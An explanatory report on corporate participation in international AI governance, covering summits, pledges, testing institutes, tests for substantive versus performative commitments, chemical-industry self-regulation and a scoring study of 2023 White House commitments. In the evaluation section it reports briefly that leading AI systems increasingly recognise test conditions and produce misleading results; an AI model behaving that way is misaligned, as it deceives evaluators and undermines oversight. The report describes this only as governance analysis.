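# How companies take part in international AI governance, and how to tell substance from show

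## Who governs AI internationally, and where companies come in

International AI governance consists of the agreements, institutions and technical work that governments use to try to steer artificial intelligence across borders. No single body is in charge. Ministers and heads of government meet at summits, the G7 and the OECD issue codes and questionnaires, a network of government testing institutes compares methods, and the United Nations now has a scientific panel and a global forum on AI. Companies take part in all of these efforts by signing pledges, providing models for testing, answering questionnaires and commenting on draft rules.

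Some of that activity changes how a company behaves or gives outsiders information they could not have learned otherwise, while some produces only a signed document and publicity. To tell the difference, a reader first has to know who the companies are, what they have that governments lack, and what each international body can ask of them.

### Three roles in the supply chain

Suppose a bank wants software to answer its customers' questions. The chain starts with a frontier developer, a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind that trains the most capable general-purpose models. It sells access to its model through an interface that lets other companies' software send text to the model and get answers back. A software firm, the application developer, uses the model to build a customer-service assistant. That firm writes the standing instructions the model follows, connects the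 model to account records and adds filters. The bank, which is the deployer, buys the assistant and puts it into its app. The bank's staff decide which customers see the assistant, what it may do to an account, and when a person takes over.

Suppose the assistant starts telling customers, wrongly, that they cannot dispute a card payment. The bank finds out first, through complaints. The software firm can search its conversation logs and check whether other clients have the same problem. Only the developer knows how it trained the model, whether its own tests found similar errors, and whether last week's update changed anything.

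The software firm and the bank are both downstream deployers, meaning they build another company's model into a product or service, or use it in their own operations. One company can fill several roles (OpenAI trains models and also runs ChatGPT), so an invitation to "industry" can easily bring in only developers. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), which advises on the panel's design, recommends an industry council with seats for general-purpose developers, application developers and deployers, to keep the panel up to date on new risks.

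### What companies hold that governments lack

Developers hold the AI models, and few governments could build their own. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites estimates that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. Companies in these two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the technical expertise to assess these models, so they depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit.

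Developers also hold the test results. An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, has a group working on tools to determine whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. To test this, the bank could run a thousand past customer queries through the assistant, have staff mark the answers and decide whether the error rate is acceptable. Testers of frontier models also look for abilities that nobody designed, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping a novice with a dangerous biological procedure. Scores depend heavily on which tools the model has, how many attempts it gets and whether its safeguards are on. Even results from careful tests need some caution, because the United Nations panel reports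 that leading systems are getting better at recognising test conditions and producing misleading results.

The public mostly learns of such tests through model cards and system cards, which developers write themselves. A model card describes a model's intended uses, performance and known limits. A system card also covers the safeguards and product around the model, and for a frontier model it can run to a hundred pages or more of evaluation results, though developers use the two names loosely. The developer picks the tests and decides what to leave out, so a card's usefulness depends on those choices. Common templates would at least make cards easier to compare. In 2026 NIST announced a group to write such templates, within a consortium that outside organisations can apply to join. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports a plan to admit qualified applicants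 first come, first served.

Deployers have evidence that laboratory tests cannot provide, because they see real customers use a model for months, in languages and situations its developers did not test. According to the same UN panel, one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. That matters a good deal to health regulators, and developers' test scores could not have revealed it.

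The panel's scientists describe a dilemma in which governments need evidence before they act, but by the time the evidence exists it may be too late. Companies have much of that evidence before anyone else, which makes all this information more valuable.

Even the United Kingdom depends on others for access to the models it tests. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* describes its AI Security Institute as the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates powerful models. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their models until US authorities judged them secure, though The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* describes this as a request. Either way, Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing its new Claude Mythos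 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

Washington reversed course in October, after British lobbying. When Bloomberg pressed the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, on whether the new arrangement would last, he said that anyone relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The episode also makes it harder to judge a company's good faith, because a developer that keeps a model from a foreign tester may be doing what its own government asked.

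### The bodies companies deal with

The AI summits are the most visible venue. Britain held the first one at Bletchley Park to discuss severe risks from frontier models. Later hosts widened the agenda, and by New Delhi adoption and development took priority. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces that shift and is the source of most of the figures below. The lower count for New Delhi comes from *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026), and the Geneva dates come from *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (Swiss Federal Office of Communications, 2026).

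| Summit | Date | Who endorsed the declaration | What to note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | November 2023 | 28 countries, with the US, China and the EU taking part | Governments and companies agree on state-led testing of new models before release |
| Seoul | May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 16 companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments |
| Paris | February 2025 | 57 states | The US and the UK decline to sign |
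| New Delhi | February 2026 | 88 or 92 countries and organisations, depending on the count | 13 developers promise to publish usage data and test in more languages |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | – | Theme: "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

The 2027 summit in Geneva will be more modest than the one in New Delhi. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that Switzerland has budgeted about 6 million francs, has dropped the usual meeting of heads of state and government to save money, and intends to ask the private sector for contributions. Sponsorship gives companies another way to be present at a summit. In a release carried by Berufsbildung Schweiz, the Swiss government has promised that contributions will not influence the summit's direction, agenda or political outcomes. The United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo.

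The G7, a group of seven large, rich democracies, began its Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October, it published guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Companies report how they apply the code through a questionnaire run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries that compares policies and sets common standards. G7 leaders also meet companies directly. In June 2026, technology chief executives sat at the table with heads of state. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) describes this as a conversation "between the powerful and the more powerful". Finlay is hardly hostile to the industry, since she runs the Partnership on AI, a non-profit founded by technology companies.

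Technical work takes place in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), whose members exchange methods and test some models together. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The members set it up in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Two members had already dropped "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June.

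The UN's two bodies are newer, and every member state has a stake in them. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. They assess evidence but do not recommend policy, so companies matter to the panel mainly as a source of data.

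The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the political half, and companies can speak there. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Every government had an equal seat, and companies, academics and civil society also took part. More than 1,500 written submissions came in beforehand. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first in these submissions, while most others put safety first. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that participants wanted to move from abstract ethics to concrete implementation. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when it will have the panel's next annual report, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page.

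### Voluntary and binding duties

None of these bodies can fine a company. They rely entirely on voluntary commitments from companies, which are public promises to a government or international body with no legal penalty for breaking them. National governments use them too. In September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on safety measures that has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).

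A binding duty is set by law, and an authority can investigate and punish breaches. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe must keep technical documentation on them, and the European Commission can fine those that do not.

A summit declaration is a promise between governments and does not bind companies. Even a treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and those states would generally need their own laws to regulate companies.

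Legal force is also an imperfect guide to practical effect. Washington's message about British testing may have been only a request, but it still changed what Anthropic did. People disagree about whether pledges can do as much. In an open letter of October 2026, around 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, argued that voluntary commitments are not enough for models capable of cyberattacks. They asked for an international body to oversee containment standards and incident reporting. A few days earlier, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Her answer leaves open who would set a standard for companies outside the Act's reach.

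### The American and Chinese positions

A binding worldwide duty on frontier developers would need the agreement of the United States and China, where nearly all of them work. At the New Delhi summit, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*). Perrigo described China as "all but absent" from the summit, which fell in the week of Chinese New Year and was hosted by a strategic rival.

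Both governments nevertheless endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which came out the day after Kratsios spoke. Singh and colleagues credit India with balancing rival approaches. They may be right, but the text was also easy to endorse. It is non-binding, Nolan found its operational details thin, and it does not contain the word "safety". A government that rejects global governance could therefore sign it without contradicting itself.

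Other countries have little leverage to push back. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Perrigo that nothing forces a global conversation when frontier development happens only in the United States and "a little bit in China".

American policy has since moved a little. Besides the reversal on British testing, a new White House task force said in October 2026 that developers must report security incidents involving their models, and Reuters saw signs of a shift in President Trump's opposition to binding safety requirements. Trump has also said he would resist attempts to rein in what he calls "super intelligence". The UK is likely to run into that resistance soon, since it plans to make a single set of global standards for frontier AI the main focus of its presidency of the G20. Until Washington and Beijing accept something firmer, international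 bodies have to work by invitation, and companies can respond through seven channels:

1. Pledges: a company promises a government or a summit that it will do something, such as publish a safety policy.
2. Reports: it describes its practices in public, for example by answering the OECD's questionnaire.
3. Joint tests: it gives access or technical help to several of the Network's institutes as they test the same model.
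4. Outside evaluators: it lets a body outside the company test its models or examine its safety practices.
5. Deployers' evidence: the software firm or the bank passes on what it has learned from real use.
6. Incident disclosure: a company tells authorities, other companies or the public when something has gone wrong.
7. Rule-making: it helps to draft standards, codes and laws, and lobbies over what goes into them.

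## What makes participation substantive or performative

A company's participation, such as signing a pledge or filling in a questionnaire, is substantive if it changes what the company does or gives outsiders information or authority they would otherwise lack. It is performative if the company earns credit for taking part but neither of these happens.

Both definitions are based on the effects of participation, although in everyday speech "performative" is closer to "insincere". Outsiders can rarely establish what a company intended, and a large company seldom has a single intention. Its safety researchers may push for a pledge to get more time for testing, while its press office wants publicity.

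Some firms adopt a standard on paper and skip the work, and the public gets the same result whatever their motive. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of voluntary rules in the American chemical industry, King and Lenox point out that some of these firms are consciously deceptive and others are naive. The risk is the same in both cases if nobody can verify or enforce the effort.

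A company's motives help predict what it will do next, since one that signed for the publicity may lose interest when the publicity fades. Substantive participation can also do harm. For example, a badly designed test could lead a developer to remove a useful safeguard.

### The five tests

The examples in this table are hypothetical.

| Test | Question | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Can we say whether the company did it? | A developer promises to pay outsiders who find security flaws in its AI systems | A developer promises to "empower" its safety team |
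| Additionality | Would it have happened anyway? | A developer delays a launch so that a government institute can finish its tests | A developer promises to publish scores that it already uses in its advertising |
| Checkability | Can someone the company does not control verify it? | The institute runs its own tests on the model | The developer announces that its own tests went well and keeps the results |
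| Consequence | Can the result change a decision? | The tests end before the launch, and the developer has said which results would stop it | The tests end after the launch, and nobody has said what a bad result would lead to |
| Durability | Can the company withdraw unnoticed? | The developer has to give public notice before it ends the institute's access | The developer rewrites its safety policy online and keeps no record of the old version |

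Specificity is one test of substantive participation, and drafters often fail it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight promises that AI companies made in 2023. The researchers found no criteria in the text for deciding whether a company had kept them, so they broke the promises down into 30 yes-or-no questions. Some are easy to answer, such as whether a company's reward scheme for reporting software flaws covers its AI systems. But the companies had also committed "generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams. The researchers could only turn this into the question of whether a company empowers its trust and safety team, which is about as vague as the promise.

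Additionality is the hardest test to apply, because it requires knowing what the company would have done without the pledge. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), the political scientists Potoski and Prakash call it the fundamental test for any voluntary programme. Researchers usually apply it by comparing members with similar non-members, which is difficult with frontier developers because there are few of them and most sign the same pledges. As a partial substitute, Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could publish a report six months after signing on what they have done for each promise and whether they changed course because of it.

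How well a company's participation can be checked depends partly on who chooses and pays the checker. An outside auditor hired by the company may still want the contract renewed. Even a fully independent check achieves little if nobody acts on it. Checks have led to action in the American nuclear industry. According to King and Lenox, the industry's own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, has twice chosen to show its assessments to the government regulator. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown after its own inspection.

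A promise can pass the durability test without being permanent. A company may have good reasons to change its policy, but people who relied on the old one need to know about the change. In *Green Clubs*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Potoski and Prakash (2013) warn that a programme's organisers can build a reputation for strict standards and then quietly weaken them, because reputations change slowly.

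Adding the tests up into a score would be a mistake. A company could make a precise promise, let anyone check it, tie a decision to the result and announce every change, even if it had promised only what it already planned to do.

### Decoupling

The standard account of why policies and practice drift apart comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*. Researchers kept finding that work in modern organisations didn't follow the departments, plans and procedures meant to coordinate it. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often adopt such structures because society expects a proper organisation to have them. A hospital or firm with the expected departments looks responsible and finds it easier to get money and support, whether or not the departments help it do its job.

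General rules rarely fit particular cases, and the rules an organisation adopts from different sources may contradict each other. If managers enforced them all, the work would suffer. If they checked how well the rules were working, they would document failure. So they keep the formal structure, let staff work things out informally, and avoid looking too closely at the results. Meyer and Rowan call this gap between formal policy and daily practice decoupling. They list typical signs of it, such as vague goals (hospitals "treat, not cure, patients"), neglected programmes, missing data on results and inspections that have become ceremonial.

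Two parts of their argument matter for AI pledges. First, decoupling depends on how easily outsiders can judge the product. Customers and governments can inspect each car a manufacturer sells, but it's much harder to show that a high-school graduate has learned too little. "Responsible development" of an AI model is also hard to judge. Second, outsiders help sustain decoupling because they too avoid inspecting organisations they want to believe in. For example, a minister who has announced a pledge at a summit has little to gain from learning that it failed.

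Decoupling doesn't require anyone to lie. Meyer and Rowan say that the good faith in a decoupled organisation is in no way fraudulent, and that it may even be the most effective way to get people to do their best under rules that don't fit. A frontier developer's staff could all believe in its safety policy while its release decisions follow commercial schedules. The theory is not evidence that this happens at any particular developer, and its main examples are schools and hospitals.

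### Voluntary programmes as clubs

Decoupling explains how a company can keep a promise only on paper, but not why a company would pay to keep one properly. Potoski and Prakash try to explain this with the economic theory of clubs.

Economists call something a club good if its supplier can keep people out and, up to a point, one person's use doesn't leave less for others. A golf course is one example, and the good reputation that a voluntary programme offers its members works in much the same way. Only members can use the programme's name, and one member's use of it doesn't stop the others from using it. Members' main expense is meeting the programme's standards, which costs far more than any joining fee. Customers, investors and regulators would like to reward responsible firms but can't tell which ones they are. Membership is supposed to show them, so that a firm gains a better reputation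 by doing something the public wants.

The organisers of such a club must decide how strict to be. Strict standards make membership mean more, but fewer firms will join. A larger membership makes the club better known, but does little to identify the leaders if every firm belongs. Governments face the same choice when they run the club. Coglianese and Nash's *Government Clubs* describes a tension between attracting members and upholding standards in the US Environmental Protection Agency's voluntary programmes. A government that wants every major AI developer on stage at its summit is under the same pressure to ask little of them.

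Members can also enjoy the reputation without doing the work. Potoski and Prakash describe three ways to prevent this, which they call "swords": outside audits, public disclosure and sanctions. They add that the right remedy depends on why a member is falling short. Some members calculate that they can get away with it, and others don't share the norms behind the programme. Others, often small firms, lack the staff or information to do what they promised, and threatening them with penalties won't provide either.

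### What happened in the chemical industry

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly on Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's main trade association launched in October 1989. Thousands of people had died after a 1984 accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

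Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, containing more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but let firms set their own targets. For example, firms had to pursue an "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but could decide which ones to reduce and by how much. King and Lenox note that a scheme to save office paper could have met this requirement. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a firm for falling short.

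To test whether the programme reduced pollution, King and Lenox used the toxic emissions figures that American plants report to the Environmental Protection Agency. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry. Then they compared how fast members and non-members improved. There were 130 member firms in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

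Firms that polluted more than others in the same line of business were more likely to be members of Responsible Care, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. The slower improvement is less certain, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That analysis had little data to work with, since it could estimate the programme's effect only from firms that joined late or left early. King and Lenox are therefore cautious about claiming that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it didn't speed it up.

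Over the same years, the whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Many members could have truthfully reported large cuts and then credited Responsible Care for them. King and Lenox showed that the programme didn't deserve this credit by comparing members with non-members, which they could do only because the law required both groups to report their plants' emissions. They remark that such a study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

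Later research was more critical of the programme's effect on pollution, but also found evidence that it reduced accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for firms choosing whether to join. They estimate that plants of member firms raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimate that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A different method gave a much smaller reduction of about two-thirds of an accident per 100 plants.

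The same programme seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution over the same years. One possible reason is that an explosion costs a plant's owner a great deal, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Anyone who calls a whole programme substantive or performative is likely to be wrong about part of it, so each promise in an AI pledge needs to be judged separately.

A rival programme, the International Organization for Standardization's ISO 14001 standard for environmental management, did better at getting firms to obey the law. Certified plants must set up a system to find and correct environmental problems, and most undergo outside audits. In 2005, Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American plants, 151 of them certified, and estimated that joining cut the time a plant spent in breach of clean-air rules by about 25 days a year.

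That estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustments, including one to account for which plants chose to join. In the unadjusted figures, certified plants were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%, a gap of only about four days a year. Potoski and Prakash have no direct evidence of why the programme worked, but regulators and plant managers repeatedly told them that the outside audits discouraged deliberate shirking. The contrast with Responsible Care fits that explanation, but the comparison is imperfect because one study measured emissions and the other breaches of the law.

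### Ethics washing and safetywashing

Critics of the AI industry call empty participation "ethics washing", a term modelled on "greenwashing". It usually means that a company or government uses talk of ethics to look responsible or to avoid regulation. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, applied the term to his own group's guidelines in 2019. He had worked on a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. In the Berlin newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he wrote that other members had pressed to remove the phrase and that the final text spoke of "critical concerns" instead. The new wording is less specific because a concern, unlike a red line, doesn't commit a company to anything that others can check.

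The term "ethics washing" is easy to overuse. Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, argued in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020) that some critics of the practice dismiss moral argument about technology altogether, which also makes companies less accountable. Most accusations of ethics washing also rest on a guess about motive, so they are hard to prove or refute.

"Safetywashing" has a more measurable meaning in a 2024 paper of that name by Ren, Basart and colleagues, which compared language models' scores on popular safety benchmarks with their general capabilities. On many of the benchmarks, though not all, more capable models scored better. A developer could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. As with the chemical industry's falling emissions, the improvement is real but would have happened anyway.

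### Two small models

Two simple calculations show when a company has a reason to keep its word and when outsiders can learn something from what it does. All the numbers are invented.

In the first, a developer has promised to test every new model for a dangerous ability. Skipping the tests saves it a cost, *s*. There is a chance, *p*, that someone finds out, and in that case it loses *L* in customers, contracts and reputation. If the developer cares only about money, it gains by skipping the tests when

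*s* > *p* × *L*

If the tests cost 20 and a developer caught skipping them would lose 100, skipping them is profitable as long as the chance of detection is below 20%. At 10%, the developer saves 20 against an expected loss of 10, a net gain of 10, while at 30% it has an expected net loss of 10. Audits and public disclosure raise the chance of detection, and sanctions raise the loss. Vague wording lowers the chance of detection, because outsiders can't prove that a company broke a promise if they can't tell what it promised.

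Whether participation is substantive also depends on who bears the loss when a company fails to follow through. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, notes that the costs of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry. If ten AI companies shared a loss of 100 equally, the one that skipped its tests would lose only 10. If the tests cost more than that, it would gain by skipping them even if it were certain to be caught.

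This model applies only to members that weigh gains against losses, not to those that act on principle or lack the skills to comply. Its assumption that detection is reliable may be wrong, since a careless evaluator might accuse an honest company. It also includes only the company's own losses, so breaking a promise could be worthwhile for the company in the model even if it would be disastrous for everyone else. Nobody knows *p* for a real AI pledge with any precision.

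In the second model, some developers take safety seriously and others don't, but customers and governments can't tell which are which. Suppose an action costs a serious developer 10 and any other developer 50, and earns either one a reputation worth 30. The serious developer gains 20 by taking it, while the other would lose 20 and so declines, which lets outsiders tell them apart. Economists call such an action a costly signal.

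Letting an outside evaluator publish its findings freely could help outsiders tell which companies test properly, because a company that has skipped its tests might face a scandal, while one that has done them might face only a few awkward paragraphs. Signing a vague pledge doesn't help, because it demands almost nothing of either company. Even a modest burden wouldn't help if it were the same for both, since both would still sign and outsiders would learn nothing from the signatures. The chemical industry's Responsible Care program even attracted the dirtier firms. King and Lenox suggest that these firms had more to gain from membership, which gave them some protection against lawsuits and bad publicity.

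This model can mislead in several ways. The costs may differ for reasons unrelated to seriousness, because a rich company can withstand a bad report that would ruin a small, careful one. A serious company may also be wrong about how good its practices are, and find out only when the evaluator publishes. The reward depends on whether an audience notices, which Potoski and Prakash treat as a separate challenge. Finally, a costly signal distinguishes between companies without necessarily changing any of them, though sending one still counts as substantive participation because outsiders learn something new.

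### Three hard cases

A deployer, such as the bank with the customer-service assistant, might spend months writing an honest 80-page report on how it manages AI risks. But regulators and customers can't use the report if it describes committees and principles and gives no error rates or examples. If nothing changes inside the bank either, its participation is performative, however sincere its staff are. The bank can fix this with a better template or some help with measurement, and a penalty would be pointless. If writing the report leads the bank to discover that nobody is reviewing the assistant's mistakes, and to appoint someone to do so, its participation is substantive even though the report is useless to outsiders.

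Suppose a developer's executives sign a testing agreement purely for the publicity and privately think it's a waste of time. A government institute gets access to the model, finds a weakness in its safeguards and tells the developer, which fixes it. This participation is substantive because the institute learned something and the model changed. The executives' cynicism is still a reason to examine whether the access will last, since they will probably end it once the publicity fades if they can do so quietly.

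The most difficult of the three cases is a company that already does what it pledges. If a developer has published detailed safety tests for years and now promises to publish them, the pledge fails on additionality because signing it changed nothing. The developer may still be the most careful in the industry, since these criteria apply only to its participation.

Judging companies by how much they improve risks unfairness, because a company that behaved badly until last month can show more improvement than one that never did. The careful company's pledge can still matter. It may make the practice harder to drop when money is short or a competitor is ahead, and it may put pressure on other companies. King and Lenox found that the chemical industry improved faster after 1990, and that firms outside the Responsible Care programme accounted for the change. One interpretation they offer is that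 the programme drew attention to those firms. A pledge could therefore change other companies' behaviour even if it is performative for its signatories.

### Can talk alone do some good?

Some scholars of organisations think critics are too quick to condemn the gap between words and deeds. *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), an article on corporate social responsibility by Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen, makes the best-known case for this view. It argues that companies can improve by announcing ideals they don't yet live up to. Public talk creates expectations, and employees, customers and campaigners can then quote the company's words back to it. If critics punished every gap, companies would promise only what they had already achieved. In the tradition the article draws on, "performative" describes words that bring something about, which is nearly the opposite of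 its meaning here.

Meyer and Rowan observed that people who take part in displays of commitment often also commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes. An AI company's safety staff, for example, may well find it easier to get money for testing once the chief executive has promised government ministers that the company will do it.

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also partly supports this argument. The industry promised to improve in 1989, and outsiders eventually held it to that promise. The programme made independent certification mandatory in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal government report that credited his research with Lenox with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. But this took more than 15 years,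 and the outsiders had emissions data that plants were legally required to report. Critics of AI companies have much less information, and what they are scrutinising changes every few months.

The main reply to the argument is that talk can delay binding rules. Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, argued in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018) that ethical commitments were becoming an alternative to regulation. Companies have an obvious interest in replacing regulation with such commitments. King and Lenox note that the chemical association's original purpose was to protect its members from harmful government regulation, and it remained strongly committed to keeping outsiders from intervening. A government that can point to a pledge may also feel less pressure to pass a law, even if no company asks it to wait.

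Pledges need not delay regulation, since lawmakers can turn them into legal duties, and the White House promises of 2023 were meant to last only until regulation on the same issues came into force. Whether pledges have delayed AI laws depends on what companies did while lawmakers were drafting them, including how they lobbied. The defence based on aspirations is most convincing when a company's words are specific enough to quote against it and the company accepts a date by which outsiders can check them. Wang and colleagues found that the White House promises had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them.

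## What companies have pledged, and whether they kept it

Governments often start by asking AI companies for a pledge, because it needs no law and can be ready in time for a summit. The table lists the four main pledges. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have signed all four.

| Pledge | Signatories | Main subject | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 16 companies by July 2024 | Testing, security and openness about new models | Nobody |
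| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Severe risks | Nobody; companies explain their own compliance |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, February 2026 | 13 developers | Usage data and testing in more languages | Companies choose their own methods |
| White House accord, September 2026 | 6 companies | Dangerous capabilities, and models that hack other systems | An outside auditor or evaluator working with each company |

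### The White House commitments of 2023

The Biden administration gathered signatures in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Adobe, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They all accepted essentially the same eight commitments:

1. Attack their own models to find dangerous behaviour (known as red-teaming), and bring in outside experts to do the same.
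2. Work toward sharing information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.
4. Reward outsiders who report flaws.
5. Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated audio and images.
6. Publish what their models can and cannot do, how people should and shouldn't use them, and which safety tests the company ran.
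7. Research risks to society, such as bias and threats to privacy.
8. Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer, and help to educate students, workers and citizens about AI.

The July promises applied only to models more powerful overall than any then available, including OpenAI's GPT-4. On a strict reading, a company could have released a new model as capable as GPT-4 without testing it and still kept its promise. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

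### How Wang and colleagues scored the promises

Wang and colleagues checked what the 16 signatories had done by the end of 2024. They used only documents that the companies had published, such as model cards, blog posts and safety policies. They scored each company on 30 yes-or-no indicators, giving one point for each indicator if the documents contained enough evidence.

The companies had agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" on dangerous capabilities and similar matters. Almost any meeting with an official could count as working toward that, so the researchers gave the point only to companies that shared something with governments that they had not made public. They excluded sales, testimony to Congress and government investigations.

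Anthropic got the point because it had agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute access to new models before and after release. Salesforce got zero. It had published more than 20 articles that officials might find useful, but anyone could read them. Palantir also got zero, although it sells a lot of software to the US government. OpenAI was the only other company of the 16 to earn the point, so the average for this indicator was 12.5%. Each indicator made up about 3.3 percentage points of a company's total score.

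Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. Disagreement on about a quarter of the scores is high for yes-or-no questions, and the team attributes much of it to the wording of the pledge.

The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date.

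All 16 companies described what their models could do, which also helps market them, but only five reported safety evaluations. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

Companies scored lowest on model-weight security, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. The detailed tables put the average at 23% because the researchers gave Palantir full marks there by default for not developing frontier models. The 92% average for watermarking also includes automatic points for companies whose models produce no audio or images. The eight companies whose models do produce audio or images averaged 84%, which was still the highest average for any commitment.

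Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, while the other signatories averaged 41%. These two comparisons largely overlap because all six Forum members signed in July. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 37%.

The companies that signed early had the best scores. The researchers think this is more likely because their business practices already fitted the pledge than because signing early made them behave better. If they are right, the pledge did little to change how these companies behaved. The study can't settle this, because it has no scores from before the pledge and none for companies that never signed.

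### Did the study measure conduct or paperwork?

The main objection to these scores is that they measure disclosure. A company that guards its model weights carefully but says nothing about it, perhaps for good security reasons, would score zero. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

Wang and colleagues accept this, and agree that publishing every detail of a security system could weaken it. But they argue that it is fair to judge companies on what they disclose, because the companies made their promises in public and say they support transparency. The method also lets each company control its own score. Each indicator on weight security had been met by at least one company, so they argue that the others could probably disclose more without harm.

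That seems a good defence of the scores as a measure of public accountability. But they don't measure conduct, and they can be too generous as well as too harsh. The researchers credited helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that undermined them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though the researchers say encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

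Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* reached similar conclusions using a different method. She wrote to the seven July signatories a year after they signed, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found that the companies had made progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but there was less evidence of progress on sharing information and public reporting.

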